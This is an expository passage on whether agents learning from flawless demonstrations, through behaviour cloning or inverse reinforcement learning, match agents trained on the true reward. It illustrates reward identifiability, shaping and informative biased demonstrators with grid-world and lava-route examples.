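# Learning from the true reward compared with learning from perfect demonstrations

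## What is being compared, and what makes a demonstration perfect?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In imitation learning, the agent instead learns from a record of an expert performing the task. Some imitation methods train the agent to copy the expert's actions directly, while others first estimate the reward the expert seems to be pursuing and then train the agent on that estimate.

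When the expert makes mistakes, an agent that learns from the expert will tend to repeat them, which is enough to explain why it does worse than an agent trained on the reward itself. The comparison is more interesting when the expert is flawless, because the agent then sees only good examples but still lacks the function that defines success, and it is not obvious how much this hurts its performance.

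### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, a robot vacuum cleaner has to return to its dock across a five-by-five grid of tiles. The state is the tile it stands on, and its actions are moves in the four directions. The dynamics give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. On bare floor a move always succeeds, while on the rug one move in ten slides the robot sideways. The true reward defines how well the task is done, and might be −1 for every move, −10 for driving into the cat's water bowl and +20 for reaching the dock. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, on every tile. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, here at most 20, and the return is the total reward over the episode. From the far corner, the shortest route takes eight moves and earns −8 + 20 = 12. An eight-move route through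 the water bowl earns 2, and a ten-move detour around the bowl earns 10.

Researchers call this whole arrangement a Markov decision process. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, score a policy π by its expected return over a horizon of H steps,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where the average runs over chance in both the policy and the dynamics. An optimal policy is one for which no other policy has a higher J. Some works drop the fixed horizon and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

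Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics only append that token to the text. On a mathematics problem, the model usually receives a reward only once, at the end, when a program called a verifier checks the answer.

### Three ways to train the same agent

An agent that learns by reinforcement from the true reward needs no demonstrations. It starts with more or less random behaviour, collects episodes, and makes the actions that led to better-than-usual returns more probable, then repeats the process with the changed policy. The vacuum cleaner, for example, would find out about the water bowl by driving into it. In the language-model version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a group of answers to one question, the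 verifier marks each right or wrong, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable.

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on a dataset of states, each paired with the action the expert took there. In the simplest form that Foster and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks the available policy that disagrees with the expert at the fewest recorded steps. The equivalent for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the expert's text given the question. The agent does not act during training, and it never learns how good an action was. A wrong turn that adds one extra move counts as the same error as a wrong turn into the water bowl.

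Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the same demonstrations but also lets the agent practise. The algorithm proposes a reward under which the expert's recorded behaviour scores higher than the agent's current behaviour, trains the agent on that reward, then compares the two again and revises the reward. The estimate need not equal the true reward, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced adversarial imitation, in which the proposed reward comes from a classifier trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. The agent earns reward for pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied the idea to language models, using a critic that receives an expert's answer and the model's answer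 to the same question and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie.

Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, splits the difficulty of reinforcement learning into exploration, which means reaching good outcomes at all, and specification, which means knowing that they were good. This distinction helps when comparing reinforcement learning, behaviour cloning and reward inference. Behaviour cloning removes both the reward and the practice, so a gap between it and reinforcement learning could come from losing either. Reward inference replaces the true reward with an inferred one but keeps the practice, so it is the cleaner test of what a reward learned from behaviour lacks, although its agent also has demonstrations that an agent trained on the true reward does not have.

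### Why researchers wanted the reward

Stuart Russell raised the problem of inferring rewards in 1998. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They hoped to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines skills and to find out what natural systems optimise.

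*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the clearest case for teaching an agent by inferring a reward from demonstrations. Its example is highway driving. A driver has to balance keeping a safe distance, staying off the kerb, holding a reasonable speed and perhaps preferring the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for these goals. In practice, engineers adjusted such rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right. Replaying a recorded drive would not help either, since the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng argued that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", so it seemed natural to learn the reward and let the agent work out how to drive.

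"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its algorithm finds a policy whose return is close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of known features. The proof does not require the algorithm to find the right weights. An algorithm can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without learning what the expert wants, though the two had looked like the same goal.

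### What "perfect" can mean

In the plainest sense, a demonstration is perfect when the expert's actions are optimal, meaning that in each state no other action would be better. The word "expert" does not guarantee this. Foster and colleagues prove their theorems for an arbitrary expert policy and say that it need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng find it helpful to think of the expert as optimal but do not require it.

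A second meaning is freedom from noise in the demonstrator's actions or in the record of them. A person steering the vacuum cleaner by remote control may press the wrong button, or a faulty log may record the wrong tile. Noise in the dynamics does not make a demonstration imperfect in this sense. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid in which 30% of actions failed and produced a random move. An optimal expert's recorded route through such a grid includes detours it did not choose, but the action it selects in each cell is still the best one available.

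A perfect demonstration can still cover little of the environment. One perfect run of the vacuum cleaner touches nine of the 25 tiles and gives no direct evidence about what to do on the other sixteen. A cloned policy that makes one wrong move, or starts somewhere else, lands on a tile with no entry in the file. Swamy describes how small errors carry the agent outside the recorded data, where it makes more errors. In larger worlds, a demonstration leaves nearly everything uncovered. The Abbeel and Ng grid has 16,384 cells, so a route of a hundred steps passes through less than 1% of them. One of their baselines copied the expert in every cell where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than their own method to get near the expert's performance, even though every action in the data was optimal. Ho and Ermon note the same sparsity in continuous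 control. With a finite sample, most state-action pairs have a recorded frequency of exactly zero, so an agent forced to match those frequencies would have to avoid all of those pairs merely for lack of data.

More demonstrations improve coverage only when the runs differ. If the vacuum cleaner always starts in the same corner and follows the same route, never crossing the rug, a million perfect demonstrations just repeat the same eight moves. Random starting points or slippery dynamics make the runs vary, but states that an optimal agent would never enter may still be missing, however many demonstrations there are. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore separates the case where the entire policy is known, including what the expert would do in states it never visits, from the more realistic case where only a finite set of trajectories is available.

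Experiments usually provide little demonstration data. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) gave their agents 11 demonstration trajectories per task. In the trajectories they prepared, they kept only every twentieth state-action pair to make the tasks harder. So a demonstration can be perfect, in the sense of optimal and cleanly recorded, even when the dataset is small and missing most of the steps.

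### Correct answers and complete reasoning

With language models, an expert can also choose whether to demonstrate a result or the work that led to it. In the version of the Countdown puzzle that Cai and colleagues used, the player combines four whole numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. A verifier accepts this solution, so it is perfect as an answer, but it leaves out the search, including the combinations that came to 23 or 30 and the decision to try division.

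Cai and colleagues trained on answers alone. For Countdown they took solutions from GPT-5 and threw out the puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, they kept the reference answers and discarded the example reasoning that comes with them. Copying an answer is then an awkward target for a model that reasons before it replies. The probability of the answer a to a question q is a sum over every line of reasoning z that could lead to it,

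π(a | q) = Σ_z π(a, z | q),

and there are far too many to add up. This was their reason for turning to an inferred reward.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used full reasoning traces instead. People wrote the traces for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Language models wrote those for MMLU-Pro, which covers many sciences, and for the clinical questions of MedReason, where doctors then checked the quality. A trace gives the learner much more information than an answer does, but it is harder to establish that a trace is perfect, since it can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own training signal, which sorts the model's traces by whether they agree with the expert's final answer and so can miss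 hidden errors. In most language-model work, then, "perfect" describes only the outcome of a demonstration.

### Who the expert is

Perfect demonstrations let an experimenter rule out the demonstrator's mistakes as the reason an agent scores badly. If the agent learned from hesitant or careless people, they may be to blame. If the demonstrations were optimal, the cause must be too little data, poor coverage, a network or training procedure that could not make use of the data, or something about the reward that optimal behaviour does not reveal. But results with perfect demonstrations are a weak guide to how a method will do with real people. Orsini and colleagues found that the design choices that work best with demonstrations from a trained agent are not always the ones that work best with human demonstrations, and they concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human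 ones.

In control benchmarks, the expert is usually an agent that the experimenters trained on the true reward. Ho and Ermon trained their experts by running a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the cost function that comes with each task, and Orsini and colleagues did much the same with a newer algorithm for their locomotion tasks. The expert's score in these studies is therefore the score of reinforcement learning on the true reward, so an imitator that matches the expert has also matched reinforcement learning. The expert is only as good as its training run, which may have stopped short of the optimum. Abbeel and Ng's small grid is an exception, because they could compute its optimal policy exactly.

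In language-model studies, the two yardsticks, the expert's performance and RLVR's, differ. GPT-5's Countdown demonstrations are all correct because Cai and colleagues removed the puzzles it failed. The small, 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained with a verifier solved 57.7% of the test puzzles. An imitator could therefore match RLVR and still perform far below the expert, or beat RLVR by learning from correct answers that the small model would seldom have found by itself.

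### Measuring the shortfall

The performance gap is the score of the agent trained on the true reward minus the score of the agent trained by the other method, both measured with the true reward. Taken alone it can mislead. Suppose that training on the true reward brings an agent to 80 points and reward inference brings it to 65. The gap is 15 points. If the untrained agent scored 20, reward inference has delivered most of the available improvement. If it scored 60, reward inference has delivered very little. The recovered share takes the starting point into account:

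recovered share = (method − untrained) / (true reward − untrained).

With a start of 20 it is 45/60, or 75%. With a start of 60 it is 5/20, or 25%, for the same gap.

Robotics researchers have long used a similar measure. The benchmark collection *D4RL* (2020) sets the average return of an agent acting at random to 0 and that of an expert to 100, and *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) still reports results on that scale. Ho and Ermon, and Orsini and colleagues, do the same with a scale from 0 to 1. The normalised score equals the recovered share when the expert was trained on the true reward and "untrained" means acting at random. Abbeel and Ng divided by the expert's performance without subtracting a baseline, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Subtracting the baseline matters most for language models, because they can usually do part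 of the task before the extra training starts. The largest model that Cai and colleagues tested, for example, already answered 44.2% of the DeepMath test problems.

The recovered share exceeds 100% when a method beats training on the true reward, and falls below zero when the method makes the agent worse. It becomes unreliable when training on the true reward brings little improvement. If that improvement is only two points, an error of one point in the method's score changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share measures improvement in score on the task tested, not how much information the agent has about the true reward. A share of 75% means that the agent made three quarters of the gain that comes from training on the true reward. An agent can make all of that gain with a reward that differs from the true one almost everywhere, provided that both favour the same behaviour in the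 situations that come up.

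## How much of a reward can be recovered from optimal behaviour?

An observer with unlimited optimal demonstrations and exact knowledge of the dynamics can learn what the expert does in every state it visits, but cannot infer a single reward from this. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. The true reward is always in this set, but the observer cannot tell from the behaviour which member it is.

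A map with three routes from a start to a goal illustrates most of the difficulties. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +10, with no discounting. The short route takes two steps, a route across lava takes three, and a detour around the lava takes four. Crossing the lava gives a further reward of either 0 or −20.

| Route | Steps | Return if lava costs 0 | Return if lava costs 20 |
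|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Lava | 3 | 7 | −13 |
| Dry detour | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The expert takes the short route in both cases.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count a reward as feasible if no action, in any state, would bring a higher expected return than following the expert. They use a recipe that generates every such reward. Leaving out the time step, it reads

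r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a),

where s′ is the next state. V(s) can be any number, and it becomes the return that the expert can still expect from state s. A(s, a) is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any number from zero upwards for the rest. One can therefore invent the value of every state and the cost of every mistake, and still end up with a reward under which the expert is optimal.

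Setting V and A to zero everywhere produces the all-zero reward. Every policy then earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. For this reason, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats finding one feasible reward as trivial and aims to recover the whole set. The all-zero reward is useless for training, since an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer the short route over the lava. It can be ruled out if the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers this kind of expert. Under the all-zero reward, all three routes would be equally good, so the expert would sometimes take the detour, but it never does.

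Positive rescaling is harder to remove. If every reward on the map were ten times larger, the routes would earn 80, 70 and 60 instead of 8, 7 and 6, and the expert would behave the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes this ambiguity by convention, requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The missing scale does not matter while the agent maximises only the inferred reward. It matters when somebody wants to add a second consideration, such as the price of electricity, and does not know how many points of inferred reward to subtract for each kilowatt-hour.

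Potential shaping changes the reward much more than rescaling does. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward for each step increases by the potential of the state the agent enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the single tile in the middle of the short route has a potential of 5 and all other tiles have 0. The reward for stepping onto that tile is then 4 instead of −1, and the reward for stepping from it to the goal is 4 instead of 9. The total reward for the route is still 8. An observer who inferred this modified reward might conclude that the expert likes the middle tile for its own sake.

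The same cancellation happens on every route. Over an episode, the extra terms add up to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀),

because each later potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Only the potential of the starting state remains, provided the potential at the end of the episode is zero or discounting shrinks it to nothing. Every policy that starts in the same place gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

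Random outcomes add another ambiguity, because an expert that maximises expected return responds only to average rewards. Suppose one in ten of the vacuum cleaner's moves on the rug slips. A reward of −1 for every move there has the same average as a reward of 0 for a normal move and −10 for a slip. If somebody polishes the floor and half the moves slip, the averages become −1 and −5, and the two rewards can favour different routes. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can take any average value wherever the dynamics have changed. They note that the result relies on writing rewards this way. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it is the same for every outcome of a move, so this ambiguity does not arise.

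### States the expert never visits

The expert never enters the lava, but its behaviour still gives some information about the reward there. If crossing the lava gave a bonus of more than 1, the lava route would earn more than 8 and an optimal expert would take it. The observer can therefore rule out bonuses above 1, but any penalty from 0 to a million remains possible. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for recorded trajectories, the reward in unvisited states can vary freely as long as the rewards on the way there deter the expert from going.

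On the original map, a learner that inferred no penalty for lava still takes the short route and earns 8, like the expert and an agent trained on the true reward. If the short route is closed, the learner calculates a reward of 7 for crossing the lava and 6 for the detour, so it crosses the lava. If the true penalty for lava is 20, it gets −13, while an agent with the true reward takes the detour and gets 6. The learner loses 19 points because of its wrong guess, even though the demonstrations were flawless and it maximised its inferred reward correctly.

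Overestimating the penalty for lava does little harm. A learner that inferred a penalty of 20 when there was no penalty would take the detour and lose one point. The decision changes at a penalty of 1, so a learner that inferred any penalty above 1 would choose as well as one that knew it was 20.

Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove a similar result with three actions. The expert always takes the best action. The other two actions differ greatly in value under the true reward, but an inferred reward can give both the same value and still make the expert optimal. Their remedy uses demonstrators who are worse than the expert, which raises the question of whether an imperfect demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one.

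### An expert whose probabilities reveal the reward

An optimal expert reveals which action is best and nothing about the margin. As Metelli and colleagues point out, even the probabilities with which it chooses carry no information, because it mixes only between actions that are equally good. Much of the theory therefore assumes a different expert, one that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and a parameter λ sets its weight. The expert's objective becomes

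E[Σₜ γᵗ(r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ | sₜ))].

This expert takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. Its demonstrations are not strictly perfect, since it gives up some return for variety, but its choice probabilities depend smoothly on how good the options are. On the three-route map with λ = 1, the probability of each route is proportional to e raised to its return. If lava carries no penalty, the expert takes the short route 67% of the time, the lava 24% and the detour 9%. If the penalty is 20, it takes the short route 88% of the time and the detour 12%, and crosses the lava about once in 1.5 billion runs. A few dozen demonstrations would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart, but telling a penalty of 20 from a penalty of 30 would take billions.

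Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much such an expert reveals. Let V(s) be the most the expert can expect from state s, entropy bonus included. The value of taking action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

The best policy under the entropy bonus chooses actions with probability

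π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms, putting in the expression for Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and λ, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, exactly one reward both produces the observed policy and gives the expert the values V. The full policy therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping, because two rewards that fit the same expert differ only in the term V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is a shaping term with potential −V.

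Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The vacuum cleaner's grid has 25 tiles and 4 actions, so its reward consists of 100 numbers. The four action probabilities on each tile add up to 1, so an entropy-regularised expert provides three independent equations per tile, or 75 in total. This leaves 25 free numbers, one for each tile, which are the shaping terms. A deterministic optimal expert also provides three comparisons per tile, but they are inequalities, showing only that the chosen action is at least as good as each of the others. The rewards that satisfy them form a region with all 100 dimensions, compared with 25 for the entropy-regularised expert.

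An observer who knows λ can also recover the scale of the reward, because an expert with doubled rewards would choose more consistently. Doubling the reward and λ together leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who has to guess λ cannot recover the scale. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Cao and colleagues for rewards that may also depend on the next state, but there the ambiguity about chance outcomes returns in addition to the ambiguity from shaping. They add that no number of recorded trajectories can determine the reward in states that no policy can reach.

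Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) distinguish two degrees of success in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Weak identifiability means knowing the differences in total reward between routes. In an environment without chance, how often each whole route is taken reveals these differences, as on the three-route map. Strong identifiability means knowing the reward of every action up to one constant, which requires routes varied enough to work out each action's reward from the totals. This can fail, for example, when a robot on a chequerboard has to make exactly 20 moves and every move changes the colour of its tile. Adding 1 to the reward on black tiles and subtracting 1 on white ones then changes the total for every route from a given start by the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal the change.

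When the horizon is finite and the reward does not change over time, one expert is sometimes enough for strong identifiability. In the same state, an expert with three steps left chooses differently from one with ten left, so its policy at different times provides several sets of equations for the same reward. But randomness in the environment can prevent even weak identifiability. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state gives 10 more reward than the others, but the expert cannot affect its chances of reaching that state, so it behaves as if all states gave the same reward.

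### The same reward under different dynamics

Shaping can go undetected in optimal behaviour because the bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it. If the reward is a function of only the state and action, whether they cancel depends on where each action leads. Suppose the 5-point bonus from the earlier example is attached to the action "take the short route" at the start, and the matching penalty to the action that leaves the middle tile. In a second environment, the same first action might lead straight to the goal. The agent would then receive the bonus without the penalty, so an expert with the shaped reward would behave differently from one with the true reward. Watching the expert in both environments can therefore reveal the shaping.

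Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that an observer can run, building on a condition from Cao and colleagues. Both experts have the same reward, so their two versions of the formula must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

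The unknowns are V₁ and V₂, one number per state in each environment. The vacuum cleaner's grid would give 100 equations for 50 unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the behaviour, so the rank of the equations is at most 49. The rank condition requires it to be exactly 49, or in general twice the number of states minus one. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the condition holds.

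The environments can even have identical dynamics if the experts discount the future differently and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. However, the observer has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors are unknown. For every pair of factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factors can therefore still find a unique reward that explains both experts' behaviour.

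Some features of a reward cannot be recovered from the behaviour of any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards in environments with an exogenous variable, which the agent's actions do not affect, such as the weather or the stock market. The vacuum cleaner would clean the same way with or without an extra point on rainy days, so failing to recover that point would not make an agent trained on the recovered reward clean any worse.

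The rank condition is of limited practical use because it gives only a yes or no answer, while real estimates contain errors. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the true reward is 1 for being in the second. In one environment, the agent lands in the first state three times in four, whatever it does. In another, it lands there one time in four, except that one action in one state shifts the odds slightly. Any shift, however small, satisfies the rank condition. But when the shift is tiny, the experts' actions hardly matter, so they behave almost at random, and the true reward with its sign reversed fits their behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to remain in the second state, the reversed reward encourages it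 to leave.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle between the sets of shaping terms that the two environments allow. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half this angle, so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse. In their windy grid world, transfer improved as stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different. The bound also gets much worse as the expert becomes more deterministic, and with the usual entropy bonus it does so exponentially. This is plausible given the lava numbers, since it takes an enormous sample to learn how bad a choice is from an expert that almost never makes it. These are worst-case guarantees, so the loss in practice may be much smaller.

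An expert with no entropy bonus also reveals more about the reward in a second environment, but each observation gives only an inequality. If the observer closes the short route and the expert takes the detour, the penalty for lava must be at least 1. That bound is all the learner needs on this map, though it doesn't distinguish a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 20.

Each new environment requires more demonstrations, so the choice of environment matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available dynamics, then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method can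 use only dynamics that someone can set up, and it cannot recover parts of the reward that none of those dynamics reveal.

### Choosing one reward from the set

With a single environment and no further data, an algorithm still needs a reward to train its agent on. Any rule for picking one of the feasible rewards adds an assumption that does not come from the demonstrations.

Maximum-margin methods pick the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell suggested this in 2000 to avoid degenerate answers such as the all-zero reward, and Abbeel and Ng built their apprenticeship algorithm on it. These methods assume that whatever the expert did not do is clearly worse than what it did. Suppose the learner gives each tile of the three-route map its own weight, limits the overall size of the weights, and maximises the expert's lead over its closest rival.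 The lead is largest when the lava route and the detour tie for second place. If the short route were closed, the learner would therefore rank the lava route and the detour equally, although they score −13 and 6 under the true reward.

Maximum-entropy methods assume that the expert chooses at random, with a route's probability growing exponentially with its reward. Cao and colleagues argue that the common version of this model implicitly treats the expert as myopic. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to its immediate reward, which amounts to setting V to the same number in every state. The reward inferred for an action then includes the value of its consequences. If a robot vacuum turned left to reach its dock, the model would assign a high reward to turning left, and a learner with that reward would have little reason to turn right if somebody moved the dock.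 Kim and colleagues add that the popular formula for a route's probability is wrong in some environments with random dynamics, where the expert cannot make the routes it prefers more likely.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead take the average of the feasible rewards, which they call the centroid. Averaging over an unbounded set requires a boundary and a weighting. They show that the usual choice, equal weight on all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies because those policies are optimal for more of the rewards. Their own weighting makes every deterministic policy equally likely in advance. They use this distribution as a neutral compromise and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it.

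For a deterministic optimal expert, the centroid reward is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π(a | s), up to scale and a constant, which Cao and colleagues call myopic. Maximising the centroid is optimal under the true reward in the original environment, but in a new one it mostly leads the agent to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tried it on a ten-by-ten grid where they had reversed the effect of every movement action, and the agent still tried to take the recorded actions in the recorded cells. That would be appropriate only if the expert cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led.

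On the lava map, their algorithm gives every action on an unvisited tile the same reward, so it treats lava as no worse than dry ground. A worst-case rule would handle the closed route better. It chooses the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall across all feasible rewards. If the penalty for lava is either 0 or 20 points, the detour can lose at most 1 point and the lava route can lose 19, so the learner takes the detour. The rule needs a limit on how low rewards can be, and the policy it chooses can depend on that limit. Lazzati and Metelli also object that the rule is generally hard to compute and can be too cautious, since a learner that assumes the worst about every unvisited tile will pass up safe shortcuts.

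## Can an imperfect demonstrator reveal more about the reward than a perfect one?

When demonstrations fit more than one reward, a learner can use a rule to choose among them. Demonstrations that fit fewer rewards would be better, and a demonstrator who makes mistakes can sometimes provide them.

### Measuring what behaviour reveals

Mutual information is the average amount by which an observer's uncertainty about one thing falls after seeing another. Here the observer sees the demonstrator's policy π and wants to know which of several candidate rewards θ is the true one:

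I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π).

H is again an entropy, this time of the observer's beliefs about the reward. With 64 equally likely rewards, it is 6 bits, because six yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. If the behaviour narrows these to eight equally likely rewards, 3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 6 − 3 = 3 bits.

A deterministic policy for n states and m actions is one of mⁿ possibilities, so learning it provides at most n log₂ m bits, or 10 bits for ten states and two actions. These bits need not be about the reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that an optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the dynamics to an observer who knows the reward but nothing about the dynamics, because every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.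 Rewards have no such symmetry. If all the candidate rewards favour the same actions, an observer can predict the optimal policy and learns nothing from watching it.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a small example in which one action earns θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the other earns 0. An optimal demonstrator always takes the action that earns θ, so the mutual information between its policy and θ is zero. A noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational) demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to β times its value. It takes the better action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ)), which for β = 1 is 73% when θ is 1, 88% when θ is 2 and 95% when θ is 3. Each value of θ produces a different rate of mistakes, so an observer who knows the policy and β can identify the reward. The noisy policy therefore reveals log₂ N bits, and because N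 can be any size, noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect behaviour. In practice, as with the lava penalties, large values of θ are hard to tell apart because the mistakes become too rare to count.

A learner that will face the same choice as the demonstrator doesn't need to know θ, since it can copy the perfect demonstrator. But Chan and colleagues also construct a case in which the learner needs to know θ exactly. In the original environment one action is always best, as before. In the i-th of a series of new environments, that action earns 0, while the other is a gamble that earns θ with probability 2/(2i + 1) and otherwise loses 1. The gamble is worth taking only if θ is at least i, so an agent that has to choose well in every one of these environments needs the exact value. The learner can infer that value from the noisy demonstrator's choices, but the perfect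 demonstrator's choices give no information about it.

### Eight biases in random environments

To see whether such cases are common, Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with eight different biases. They did not use real people because an experimenter cannot assign a person a bias and does not know a person's true reward. A rational planner finds the value of each state from the Bellman equation,

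V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

which picks the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Each bias alters one part of it.

| Bias | How the simulated demonstrator plans |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Exaggerates or flattens the differences in probability between outcomes |
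| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the probability of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect | Compresses large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Cares about the best single reward along the way, not the total |
| Myopic discount | Discounts the future too steeply |
| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

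The experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, in which every action could lead to either of two states. Three states had rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate rewards. The learner saw trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps and knew both the type and the strength of the demonstrator's bias. It updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, so approximation error could not cause a bad result. The score was the log loss, −log P(θ* | ξ), where θ* is the true reward and ξ the trajectory. It is low when the learner gives the true reward a high probability. On average it equals H(θ) − I(θ; ξ), so a lower average loss means the demonstrator revealed more about the reward.

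With enough data, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting that beat the rational demonstrator. The advantage was largest with 30 steps. Optimism did best, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise. At the best setting for the illusion of control, the demonstrator treated likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.

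Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, as expected when a demonstrator acts almost at random. The statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias, chosen after seeing the results. The experiment therefore shows that useful amounts of bias are easy to find in random environments, but does not show that a typical biased person is more informative than a rational one.

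### Why short-sighted behaviour can help

The results were similar on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two reward cells, where one move in five slipped sideways. The demonstrator lost 10 points for falling into a hole, and each reward cell was worth between 0 and 4. The rational demonstrator went round the hole towards the larger reward whether the cells were worth 4 and 1 or 4 and 0. A demonstrator that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1 but not when it was worth 0, so an observer could tell the two cases apart.

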